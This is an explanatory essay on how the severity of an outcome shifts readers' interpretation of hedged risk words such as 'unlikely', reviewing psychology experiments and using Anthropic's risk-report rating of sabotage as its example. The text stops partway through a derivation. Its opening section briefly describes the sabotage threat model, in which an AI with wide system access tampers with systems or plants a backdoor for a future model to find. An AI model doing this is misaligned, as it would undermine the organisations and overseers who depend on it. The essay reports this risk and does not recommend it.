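# How the severity of an outcome changes the reading of hedged risk language in AI system cards and risk reports

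## What is a hedged risk statement, and what can a reader get wrong about it?

A hedged risk statement rates the risk of a possible harm in words, such as "unlikely" or "low", without giving a figure. AI developers write such statements about the worst things their models might do. One example is in the chapter on sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Sabotage here means that an AI model with wide access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, by mistake or in pursuit of dangerous goals, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic wrote that it believed the risk of catastrophic outcomes from such actions by Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, to be "very low but not negligible".

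Anthropic supports those five words with a detailed analysis, which lists eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe and grades the factors that limit the danger in each as weak, moderate or strong. But the sentence is hard to use as a forecast because it contains neither a probability nor a time period. One reader can take it to mean a chance of one in a hundred and another a chance of one in a million, and neither has misread it. Readers might also assume that the rating holds until the next report, since Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, but one of the eight routes is a security backdoor that Claude plants for some future model to find, and the harm from that could come much later.

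Anthropic also specifies the size of the harm only loosely. Its footnote explains "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, though these differ greatly in severity. The sentence expresses Anthropic's confidence only through the words "we currently believe".

Hedged risk statements appear in two kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from all its models and safeguards together. Anthropic's risk reports also cover models that the company runs only internally.

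Psychologists have for decades studied verbal probabilities, the words and phrases that express how likely something is. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of the field, covers verbs ("I suspect"), adverbs ("perhaps") and nouns ("a hope", "a risk"), all of which speakers can strengthen, weaken or negate. "Very low" fits awkwardly among these terms because Anthropic applies it to the word "risk", and a risk is more than a probability.

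### Probability, risk and confidence

The probability of an event is the chance, from 0 to 1, that it happens within some period. Risk combines that chance with how bad the event would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × size of the harm

In a hypothetical example, an industrial accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening next year and would kill 100 people, while a particular kind of pandemic has a 1 in 100,000 chance and would kill a million.

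- Accident: 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths
- Pandemic: 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths

The expected harm is the same, but the probabilities differ by a factor of ten thousand. An analyst who grades risk by expected harm has to use the same word for both events, while one who grades it by probability might call the accident "unlikely" and need a far stronger term for the pandemic. Suppose a report describes the pandemic as a "very low risk". If the author meant probability, the sentence is true, even though the pandemic's expected harm is as high as the accident's. If the author meant expected harm, and ten expected deaths a year is too many to count as "very low", then the author must think the probability is well below 1 in 100,000. A reader who guesses wrong about which quantity the author meant can misjudge the risk by orders of magnitude.

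Anthropic probably meant "risk" to combine likelihood and magnitude, since it discusses the two under separate headings for sabotage and then gives a single rating. It also reasons about expected harm in at least one place, where it supposes that AI models raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half and concludes that the expected harm from sabotage is then about half that of the catastrophe risks it is being compared with. For example, if the catastrophe had a 2% chance to begin with, sabotage would raise it to 3%, and the extra percentage point would carry half the expected harm of the original two. This makes the rating harder to interpret, because part of what Anthropic rates as "very low" is the chance of an event that does harm by making another event more likely. Someone who skims the summary table is unlikely to work this out and may well read the rating as a plain probability.

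Confidence is how good the evidence for a judgment is, and it can be high or low whatever the probability. One doctor may have followed ten thousand patients on a drug while another is guessing about a new drug, and both may put the chance of a serious side effect at 1%. One more bad case would barely change the first doctor's estimate but could easily double the second's.

The American intelligence officer Sherman Kent drew a similar line in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He imagined an officer briefing others on aerial photographs, who reports that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military and that the country's government may later lengthen the runways. Strong circumstantial evidence supports the first judgment, enough to take the case "90 percent of the way", in Kent's phrase. Almost no evidence supports the second, and the government may not yet have decided. Kent wanted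 analysts to reserve the word "possible", without a modifier, for judgments like the second, where the matter is important but nobody can honestly put odds on it.

In one of its ratings, Anthropic separates the level of risk from its uncertainty about that level, calling the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons a "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The phrase "very low but not negligible" doesn't make this distinction. "Not negligible" could express a belief that there is a small but real probability of harm, or it could mean that the evidence doesn't support a lower estimate.

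Teigen describes research by Ülkümen and colleagues, who found that writers tend to use "chance" and "likely" for uncertainty in the world, and "sure" and "confident" for the state of their own knowledge. But the same expression can serve for both, and people then give different numbers depending on the phrasing. In an experiment by Løhre and Teigen, people would say "I am 70% certain" that a given runner would win a race, but "it is 60% certain" that the runner would win. "We believe" is also ambiguous. In the vocabulary of American intelligence estimates, Kent lists it as a synonym for "probable", which he puts at about 75%. A reader trained in that tradition could take Anthropic's "we currently believe" as a probability applied to another probability, while most readers will take it as a sign of modesty or skip over it.

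### Readers disagree about the bare words

Even if a writer states that the word expresses only a probability, readers still attach different numbers to it. The best-known demonstration of this was accidental.

In March 1951 Kent and the other members of the US Board of National Estimates issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had in mind. Kent said his own were 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest spread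 in between.

The disagreement among the writers shook Kent most. They had worked on the text together and approved the same sentence, yet some of them thought an attack four times as likely as others did. His remedy was an early translation table, a published list that assigns a numeric range to each verbal probability. A survey by Wark, a fellow intelligence writer, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about the other expressions.

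The larger studies suggest that a badly chosen phrase partly explains the Yugoslav episode. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies in which students, physicians, science writers and others put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study, despite differences in occupation, question format and context. *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006) documents Mosteller and Youtz's own contribution, a postal-style questionnaire sent to the 637 members of an association of science writers in the United States and Canada, 238 of whom replied.

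"Possible" was the exception, because people read it in two different ways. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which uses the Mosteller and Youtz averages as a human benchmark, gives it a mean of about 37%, but that figure falls between the two readings and describes neither well. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019) explain the split in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*. Some respondents took "possible" literally, as covering anything between 0% and 100%, while others thought of things that hardly ever happen. Kent had noticed the same two usages and concluded that analysts should never put an adjective in front of "possibility", a rule that "serious possibility" breaks.

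Estimates for "unlikely" are more consistent. In the benchmark, the means for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, whereas perfect opposites would add up to 100%. If "likely" means around 70%, the usual figure, "unlikely" means about 15%. Later pooled estimates are similar. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed studies of lay readers and found 17.7% for "unlikely" and 43.3% for "possible". The lookup table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists 19.8% and 46.4%. Both collections include a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

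Mosteller and Youtz also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding "very" to an expression moves it about halfway towards the nearer end of the probability scale. By that rule, "very unlikely" should mean about half the probability of "unlikely", and its value in the 2026 lookup table, 11.6%, is roughly that.

Group averages are one thing, and the individual who opens a risk report is another. In the health studies that recorded the full range of answers, Andreadis and colleagues found people who put "unlikely" at 0% and people who put it at 85%. Extremes like these may owe something to carelessness, so the middle of the distribution is more telling. The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz that Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, released in 2026, with 19 phrases and no outcome attached to any of them. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the answers of its 5,174 participants:

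| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly unlikely" | 5% | 1–20% |
| "Unlikely" | 20% | 5–30% |
| "Realistic possibility" | 60% | 25–80% |

Even for "unlikely", a reader near the top of the ordinary range has in mind six times the probability that a reader near the bottom does. For "highly unlikely" the factor is twenty. The low phrases look fairly precise in percentage points but are the loosest of the three in ratios, which matters a great deal when the event is a catastrophe and the reader most needs to know whether its probability is 1% or 20%. "Realistic possibility", which resembles the wording that caused trouble in the Yugoslav estimate seventy-five years ago, has the widest spread in percentage points of any phrase in the quiz. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the phrase also has an official meaning in the United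 Kingdom, a 40–50% chance, and that the median participant's answer was outside that range.

Expertise does not seem to remove this disagreement. The quiz attracted mostly well-educated native speakers of English, who should, if anything, agree more than the general public. Willems and colleagues asked 881 native speakers to interpret 29 Dutch phrases in deliberately bland sentences about plans, hotels and sports teams, and the answers varied widely among both statisticians and non-statisticians.

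The disagreement is mainly between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews literature which suggests that individuals are fairly consistent, so someone for whom "likely" means at least a 50% chance tends to keep using it that way. Some studies dispute this, because the same person can read a word differently when the subject changes. Willems and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which rain is forecast as "likely" next June in both Manchester and Barcelona. Most people will put a higher number on the word for Manchester because it rains more there. They are influenced by the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind normally happens.

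The harm an outcome would cause might also change the probability readers attach to the same hedged phrase. This change is a severity effect only if nothing else about the outcome differs. Terrible events are mostly rarer than trivial ones, so a reader who gives a terrible event a lower probability may be thinking of its base rate.

Kent found that readers interpret the same word differently, with some guessing too high and others too low. A writer who knows the average interpretation still knows where the middle of the audience is. Severity might instead shift the whole audience in one direction. Researchers mostly collected averages for bare words or everyday events, so those averages would then be the wrong guide for a sentence about catastrophe. Does severity add such a shift to the ordinary spread, and if so, does it lead someone who reads that the probability of a catastrophe is "very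 low but not negligible" to guess higher or lower?

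## Do readers attach a higher probability to "unlikely" when the outcome is worse?

Experiments have found effects in both directions. In most of the early experiments, readers attached a lower probability to a phrase when the outcome was worse. In later experiments, which described a single event and changed only the damage it would do, they attached a higher probability when the damage was worse. Base rates explain much of the disagreement, because readers know that terrible events are mostly rare.

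Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox measured how much base rates affect the reading of probability and frequency words in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986). They asked professional weather forecasters to judge statements about medical situations, and students to judge matched forecasts of events that differed in how common they were. Readings rose strongly with the base rate for neutral and high-probability words, such as "possible" and "usually", but the base rate mattered much less for low-probability words, such as "rarely". The students seemed to give a kind of average of the word's meaning and the event's base rate.

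When readers average a word's usual meaning with the base rate of the outcome, the averaging can hide an effect of severity. Suppose a reader takes "possible" to mean 40% on its own and averages that with the base rate. The reader will then take it to mean 50% for a mild symptom that 60% of patients get, and 25% for a grave symptom that 10% get. If the gravity of the second symptom adds ten percentage points, the 25% becomes 35%. An experimenter who compares 35% with 50% will conclude that severity lowers the reader's estimate, although it has raised it. The base rate should have less effect on readings of "unlikely", but an experimenter who hasn't controlled for it can't tell how much less.

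### Medical risks

Weber and Hilton tried to separate the two influences in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). Their participants were 85 undergraduates, according to Andreadis and colleagues. In one experiment, the students imagined a doctor telling them they had, for example, a "slight chance" of some condition, and estimated the probability they thought the doctor had in mind. The conditions ranged in severity from warts to stomach ulcers to skin cancer.

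*Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) reports that students in Weber and Hilton's research at first gave lower probabilities for more serious medical conditions, which Weber and Hilton attributed to base rates. When Weber and Hilton told the students that all the conditions were equally common, the probabilities rose with severity until the conditions became life-threatening, then began to fall. Cancer received a lower probability than conditions of moderate severity.

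The fall is the important part of this result for anyone interested in catastrophes, but other writers leave it out. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express uncertainty, cites the experiment for the simpler rule that, at equal base rates, a phrase signals a higher probability when the consequences are worse. The abstract of Weber and Hilton's paper doesn't specifically support either version. It attributes the differences between contexts to both perceived severity and perceived base rate, and adds that there were still strong context effects that neither could explain.

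The fall may also have occurred because the students only half believed the claim that skin cancer is as common as warts. Their ordinary sense that deadly diseases are rare would then have lowered the numbers for the deadliest conditions and produced the same curve that Patt and Schrag describe.

Other medical research mostly found that people gave the same phrase a lower probability when the outcome was worse. Some of this research grew out of an interest in the courts. *Verbal Expressions of Probability in Informed Consent Litigation* (Merz, Druzdzel and Mazur, 1991) reviewed more than 450 American court opinions, issued over forty years, in cases about whether doctors had properly warned their patients. It examined how often physicians testified about risks in words, and whether the same word stood for the same number each time. Two of the three researchers then asked patients a similar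 question.

Mazur and Merz (1994), in *How age, outcome severity, and scale influence general medicine clinic patients' interpretations*, told 210 patients at a veterans' clinic that their surgeon believed a complication was "rare". For some patients the complication was severe pneumonia, and for others it was death from the anaesthetic. The patients gave a lower probability for death. Death from anaesthesia is in fact much rarer than pneumonia after surgery, so the patients may have been using what they knew about how often each occurs.

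The same problem affects the pooled figures for health risks from Andreadis and colleagues, who combined three studies for each entry:

| Phrase | Mild outcome | Severe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Rare" | 14.1% | 10.1% |
| "Common" | 50.5% | 43.1% |

Both gaps are in the opposite direction to a severity effect, but they are modest, and the margins of error overlap, widely for "rare" and barely for "common". Most of these studies concerned the side effects of medicines, and patients have good reason to expect severe side effects to be less frequent than mild ones. The figures are therefore a useful guide to how patients will interpret a leaflet, but they don't isolate the effect of severity.

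Fischer and Jungermann (1996) dealt with base rates more directly. In *Rarely Occurring Headaches and Rarely Occurring Blindness*, they supplied the base rates and found no effect of severity. This is the clearest null result in the literature, but someone who has just read how often a side effect occurs may use that number and pay little attention to the word or the harm.

### A hurricane and a snow flurry

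Patt and Schrag studied the question outside medicine, with writers as well as readers. They were interested in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which had begun to use words such as "unlikely" for fixed ranges of probability. They randomly gave each of 152 science undergraduates at Boston University one of four questionnaires.

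Half the students took the role of the audience. They imagined watching a weather report in early September that described an event as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and chose one of seven probability ranges for it. For some, the event was a powerful hurricane near Bermuda turning towards Boston and devastating the region. For the others, it was a cold front bringing a few snow flurries. The most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries. Several students chose a range below 1% for the hurricane.

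The other students played the weather presenter. They learned that the National Weather Service put the chance of the event at 10%, and they had to choose a term to describe that chance to their viewers. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events. But students given the hurricane chose "medium likelihood", "likely" or "very likely" more often than those given the flurries, who more often chose "very unlikely".

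In Patt and Schrag's view, presenters exaggerate the chance of a dangerous event, and viewers expect this and discount what they hear. A presenter may call a 10% chance of a hurricane a "medium likelihood", and viewers correctly understand it as 10%. But if a careful author stops exaggerating and readers keep discounting, they will underestimate the risk.

In their hypothetical example, a hurricane has a 10% chance of striking and would do $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is $1 million. Readers who discount the probability to 5% will prepare for a loss of only $500,000. The same readers might overestimate the chance of flurries, at 15% instead of 10%, but with only $10,000 at stake this adds just $500 to the expected loss. The overestimate is too small to offset the underestimate, so the audience as a whole prepares for too little.

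This is a plausible story, but the experiment can't establish it. Hurricanes are rarer than snow flurries in most people's minds, so the audience might have given the lower number for that reason alone. (Boston hardly ever sees snow in September, so on the date in question the flurries may actually have been the rarer event. But a student who thinks of flurries probably thinks of an ordinary winter's day.)

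Rarity might also explain why presenters choose stronger probability words for severe outcomes. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) point out that a 40% chance could reasonably count as "likely" if the normal figure is 20%, and as "unlikely" if it is 60%. By that reasoning, a presenter would use a strong word for a 10% chance of a hurricane because it is so far above the usual risk.

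Base rates can also affect the choice of word in the opposite direction. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which a traveller has a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. Participants who thought the traveller was going to Calcutta tended to choose phrases like "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought the destination was Honolulu tended towards "quite unlikely". The stated probability was the same, but participants tended to choose phrases that implied a higher probability for the place where malaria is more common. So it is hard to say how rarity should have affected the presenters' choices, or how much of the remaining difference is due to severity.

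### One event with different consequences

In *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) kept the base rate constant by describing the same event, a rise in sea level, with two different outcomes. The rise would submerge an island in one version, while high cliffs protected the island in the other. Both versions described the rise as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", the phrase that Patt and Schrag had used, and readers estimated the probability of the rise itself. They gave a higher probability when the island would be lost.

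This is the cleanest evidence for a severity effect because the experimenters didn't have to persuade anyone that two very different events were equally common. Harris and Corner's three studies also included scenarios about nanotechnology and nuclear hazards.

| Study | Participants | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | .081 |
| 2 | 83 | .087 |
| 3 | 191 | .04 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors in the experiment. Severity accounted for 8.1%, 8.7% and 4%, so most of the variation had other causes. If two groups of equal size each read one version, these shares would correspond to gaps of roughly 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations between the groups' average answers. A randomly chosen reader of the more severe version would then give a higher number than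 a randomly chosen reader of the other version about two times in three, or three in five for the smallest effect.

The effects can be roughly converted to percentage points using Kucharski's online quiz, where the middle 80% of answers for "unlikely" ran from 5% to 30%. That range implies a standard deviation of about ten points, which would make the effects four to six points. A reader who would normally put "unlikely" at 15% might put it at 20% when the outcome is bad. This is only a rough estimate, because the spread comes from different people and a slightly different phrase. The effect is much smaller than the ordinary disagreement between readers, but it raises the whole audience's estimates.

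An experiment needs about 90 participants to have a four in five chance of detecting the larger effects, and about 190 for the smallest. Harris and Corner had just about enough. Studies of this size that find an effect tend to overstate it, and Harris and Corner's largest study also gave the lowest of their three estimates, so that estimate, 4%, is probably the safest to rely on. A null result from a few dozen people would be weak evidence against an effect, because a sample that small could easily miss one.

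A similar effect appears without probability words. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an experiment in which participants saw a grid of cells representing apples, some of them bad, and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad one at random. They gave a higher estimate when the bad apples were "fatally poisonous" than when they were "sour". The grid showed the proportion of bad apples, so different assumptions about the base rate can't explain the result. The paper treats the severity effect as reliable enough to use as a check that its method can detect a bias. According to Liefgreen and colleagues, other researchers have also found the effect with percentages and ratios.

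If severity changes people's estimates of a probability they can see, then some of the effect Harris and Corner found with the island may have little to do with the meaning of "unlikely". Their result would still matter for anyone who writes about risk, but replacing the word with a number might not remove the effect.

Research on criminal cases and health also supports the effect. In *Interpreting Claims in Offender Profiles*, Villejoubert and colleagues (2009) studied the phrases police advisers use to describe the probable characteristics of an unknown criminal, taking base rates and perceived dangerousness into account. Liefgreen and colleagues cite forensic and health studies as demonstrations of the effect. Among the health researchers, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) attribute it to politeness.

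Put side by side, the results depend a good deal on what each experimenter did about base rates:

| Experiment | Outcomes compared | Base rates | Reading for the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Hilton | Warts to skin cancer | Students told they were equal | Higher, then lower again |
| Mazur and Merz | Pneumonia, death | Not controlled | Lower |
| Fischer and Jungermann | Side effects of differing severity | Supplied | No difference |
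| Patt and Schrag | Flurries, hurricane | Not controlled | Lower |
| Harris and Corner | Island safe, island lost | Same event | Higher |

Readers attached a lower probability to "unlikely" for worse outcomes when experiments didn't control the base rate, but a higher one when the event was identical. Results were mixed in the experiments that told people the base rate and relied on them to take it in. The most natural conclusion is that severity raises readings a little and assumed rarity lowers them, often by more.

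A severity effect can therefore be real and still not show in practice, because nobody equalises the base rates outside the laboratory. Someone who reads that a catastrophe is "unlikely" will probably also think that catastrophes are rare, and their probability estimate will reflect both that belief and the severity of the outcome.

A gap between two readings doesn't show which is closer to what the writer meant. Liefgreen and colleagues say of their own results that people may be exaggerating the chance of severe events or underrating the chance of mild ones.

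### How severity affects the choice of words

Liefgreen and colleagues carried out the largest study of communicators, with 363 weather scientists and forecasters in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Forecasters there are adopting a system in which they issue a warning by ticking a cell in a grid. The columns give the severity of the impact, from minimal to severe, and the rows give its likelihood: "very low", "low", "medium" or "high".

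The researchers described an impact, gave its probability as a number, and asked the forecasters which cell they would tick. Unlike the students in Boston, who could stress the hurricane's danger only by choosing a stronger probability word, the forecasters could record severity in a separate column. Many still chose a higher likelihood row for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same numerical probability.

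The effect did not appear consistently across countries. A pilot study with 150 forecasters found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. The main study, with 213, found it in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. Indonesia and the Philippines, the two countries in both studies, therefore each showed the effect only once. Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the main study did not find the effect in Malaysia and the Philippines because the survey was not in the participants' first language. That may be part of the explanation, but it fits poorly with the pilot, which found the effect in the Philippines.

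The researchers put more weight on the forecasters' own judgments of severity. In every country and both studies, forecasters who ticked a more severe column also tended to tick a higher likelihood row. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single tick sets both the column and the row, and a forecaster who wants a more alarming colour on the grid may have to raise both. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it wasn't the main cause.

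Liefgreen and colleagues acknowledge that base rates are a problem here too, since severe impacts are rarer than minor ones and a given probability may therefore seem high for a severe impact. They also mention unpublished work of their own that used Harris and Corner's method, changing the consequences of a single weather event. Participants still chose stronger words when the consequences were worse.

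The forecasters then switched roles and estimated the probability that warnings on the grid implied. Overall, at each of the four likelihood levels, they gave higher probabilities for severe impacts than for minor ones. If Patt and Schrag were right about discounting, the forecasters, who had just inflated the likelihood of severe impacts themselves, should have known to adjust it back down.

Rarity can't easily explain this, because it should have lowered the numbers for severe impacts. The result is unusually relevant to risk reports because one of the four levels was "very low". The effect again varied by country, holding at every level in Indonesia and Vietnam, only for "medium" and "high" in Malaysia, and at no level in the Philippines.

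Where the effect does hold, the writer's shift and the reader's shift add up. Suppose a forecaster thinks a severe flood has a 20% chance and ticks "medium", but would have ticked "low" for a minor flood with the same chance. A colleague then reads "medium" as a higher number than usual because the flood is severe. Among Patt and Schrag's students, by contrast, the writers' exaggeration and the readers' discount roughly cancelled out.

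Few of the forecasters seemed to know that they were inflating the likelihood. When the researchers showed them two versions of a warning and asked which they would issue, only 17% to 32%, depending on the country, picked the one with the inflated likelihood. Their descriptions of their habits were unrelated to what they had done in the task. Experience with this kind of forecasting and with the grids made no difference.

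Earlier warnings could also affect later estimates of likelihood. In some scenarios, forecasters issued one warning three days before the event and another the day before. In Indonesia and Vietnam, forecasters who had first warned of a severe impact gave a higher final likelihood than those who had first warned of a minor one, although the final information was identical. This could be reasonable, since the earlier forecast may still be useful evidence. Still, the result suggests that a reader's or writer's starting point matters when an organisation publishes successive assessments.

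Liefgreen and colleagues note that in conversation between two people, speakers sometimes choose weaker words for severe outcomes to soften bad news. They expect this to matter less in official warnings to a large public, where the danger is that people will fail to act. A company reporting on the dangers of its own product differs from both kinds of speaker, and no participant in these experiments took that role.

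### Extreme harms and very small probabilities

The experiments cover only a small part of the vocabulary that risk reports use. The best-controlled result depends heavily on the phrase "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", which combines two terms and lets readers choose between them. Other experiments tested "slight chance", "rare" and the four labels on the forecasters' grid. Many of the participants were students, but the forecasters were professionals, and they were no less prone to the effect than one might expect amateurs to be.

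The range of harms is narrower still. Harris and Corner compared a harmful outcome with a neutral one, and the harms in this literature reach thousands of deaths at most. People read "unlikely" as a somewhat higher probability when an island would drown than when it wouldn't, but this doesn't show that the probability they assign keeps rising as the harm grows from thousands of deaths to billions. The effect might level off once an outcome is bad enough. It might also reverse, as Weber and Hilton's apparently did for life-threatening illness. That reversal is a weak reason to expect lower readings for catastrophes, because it comes from a few medical conditions and a small group of students, and imperfect belief in the equal base rates could explain it. But the island experiments can't rule out a reversal, because they never tested a series of harms of increasing size.

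Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. Patt and Schrag's lowest option was "less than 1%", so students who thought of one chance in 150 and one in a million had to give the same answer. Only Mazur and Merz used scales with lower options. Some patients got a scale that went down to less than one in a million and others got one that stopped at less than one in a thousand, and the choice of scale changed their answers.

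It is also unclear how an effect measured near 15% would carry over to much smaller probabilities. If severity raises a reading from 15% to 20%, the effect could be to add five percentage points or to increase the reading by one third. For a reader who would otherwise think of one chance in a thousand, adding five points gives about 5%, which would turn a remote danger into a pressing one, while an increase of one third gives about 0.13%, which would hardly matter. No experiment has tested which of the two happens.

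## Why would severity change what a word means to a reader?

Psychologists have proposed at least four explanations. Readers may suspect that the writer has softened bad news. They may guess high because underestimating the risk would hurt them more than overestimating it. They may also mistake how easily they can picture a terrible outcome, or how upsetting it is to think about, for a sign that it is likely. Each explanation implies that the severity effect should disappear under different conditions, so experiments can distinguish between them.

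| Explanation | The effect should disappear when |
|---|---|
| Politeness | The reader has no reason to suspect tact |
| Asymmetric loss | Nobody can act on the estimate, or both kinds of error cost the same |
| Ease of imagining | The severe outcome is no easier to picture than the mild one |
| Misattributed arousal | The reader blames the feeling on something else |

### Hedges as tact

People often use probability words when they aren't in doubt. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert give the example "your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you", in which "possibly" softens a criticism the speaker is sure of. They cite a count by Youmans in which 39% of the probability terms used by American English speakers served to protect someone's "face", or public self-esteem, and not to express a likelihood.

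A doctor who tells a patient that they may go deaf has worse news to soften than one who warns of insomnia. Bonnefon and Villejoubert therefore expected more people to hear "possibly" as tact when the illness was deafness. Those people would assume that the doctor thinks the illness is quite likely, which would raise the average probability inferred for deafness.

They measured the readings with membership functions, which are curves showing how well a reader thinks each probability from 0 to 1 fits a given phrase. To draw one, an experimenter asks the reader to rate a series of probabilities instead of naming a single number. For "unlikely", a reader might give 10% and 20% the top rating, 30% a middling one and 60% a zero. The curve peaks at the probability that fits best, and its width shows how vague the phrase is to that reader.

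In the experiment, 810 French adults imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and gave a score to each of ten probabilities from 10% to 100%. They did the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, at around 4% incidence. Participants also said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of real uncertainty or to break the news tactfully.

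| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak, all participants | .59 | .67 |
| Share who read the word as tact | 17.4% | 60% |
| Average peak among those who read it as tact | .71 | .74 |
| Average peak among those who read it as uncertainty | .57 | .55 |

People who interpreted the doctor's motive the same way gave nearly the same number for both illnesses. Almost all of the gap arose because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness than about insomnia. If 60% had thought so for insomnia too, its average peak would have been about .65 instead of .59. Severity made no difference among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was really uncertain about both illnesses, whose peaks were .57 for insomnia and .56 for deafness.

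This result doesn't prove that suspecting tact caused the higher numbers. Participants gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's motive, so some may have chosen a high number for another reason and then decided that tact explained it. The 295 were also selected for giving the same motive for both illnesses, so they may have been people who treated the two questions alike, and their two peaks were very strongly correlated.

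People can also easily hear "possibly" as tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected that "probable" would work less well this way, and they didn't test "unlikely". A doctor who is sure that a patient will go deaf might call deafness "possible" to be tactful, but calling it "unlikely" would be closer to a lie.

If a speaker has softened a risk out of tact, a reader who takes the word to mean a higher probability isn't making a mistake. Harris (2009), in the doctoral thesis *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, points out that a listener who knows this convention is undoing the speaker's softening. But if a doctor meant the word literally, a patient who corrects for tact will read the risk as higher than the doctor intended.

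### Do speakers soften bad news?

The evidence from experiments on speakers is mixed. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (2013), Juanchich and Sirota told people to be informative, tactful or cautious when passing on bad news whose probability was fixed. The tactful and cautious speakers chose weaker phrases, but people told to be tactful may look for a way to show it.

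Sirota and Juanchich (2015) removed the instruction in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*. They asked 132 Americans to imagine telling a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's used car would break down, or that the friend's shares would lose their value. Participants picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason for choosing it. About 42% of the reasons were tact or self-protection, which the questionnaire described as being cautious "in case I could be wrong".

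The researchers also asked each participant what number each phrase stood for. By those numbers, tactful speakers conveyed a probability 6.8 percentage points lower, and self-protective speakers 11.6 points lower, than speakers who only wanted to inform. But the speakers who only wanted to inform conveyed about 57%, which was too high, so tactful speakers were almost exactly right on average. A friend who assumed they meant a higher probability, to allow for tact, would have been less accurate.

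*Politeness and the communication of uncertainty* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants played a health specialist and wrote a letter about a diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and had more words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", but they had no more hedges such as "possibly" or "maybe", even though a patient's feelings are much more at risk than a colleague's. This counts against the idea that people commonly soften bad news with probability words, at least when they have a whole letter in which to be kind in other ways, though readers might still mistake a hedge for tact.

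Politeness also can't be the whole explanation. Severity raised readings in Harris and Corner's island experiments, where the source is most naturally imagined as a scientific panel describing the sea level. Such a panel has no particular listener's feelings to spare. Scientists might soften a forecast to avoid causing alarm, but that is a different motive and would need its own evidence. Readers can also suspect that a number has been softened out of tact, as Sirota and Juanchich argue in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* (2012). But in the experiment with the poisonous apples, people estimated a proportion they could see for themselves, so they had nobody's wording to interpret.

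### The cost of guessing too low

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, explains the effect by the consequences of misjudging a probability. Suppose a doctor tells a patient there is a "slight chance" of skin cancer. A patient who takes this to mean too low a probability may skip the check-ups that would have caught the cancer in time, and die. One who takes it to mean too high a probability has some unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved. This is an asymmetric loss, meaning that guessing too low and guessing too high do different amounts of harm. For a slight chance of an upset stomach, neither mistake matters much.

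Weber describes the idea in words, but a short derivation shows how far the reader's guess should move. Suppose a reader thinks that the writer could have meant any probability within some range, and has to settle on one estimate, *q*. Each percentage point by which *q* is too low costs *c_u*, and each point by which it is too high costs *c_o*. Raising *q* slightly is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is greater than the expected cost:

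c_u × P(intended value is above q) > c_o × P(intended value is below q)

The reader should stop when the two sides are equal. If *F* is the probability that the intended value is below *q*, then the other side of the range has probability 1 − *F*, and

c_u × (1 − F) = c_o × F

F = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best estimate is therefore a quantile, the point in the range with a share *c_u / (c_u + c_o)* of the probability below it.

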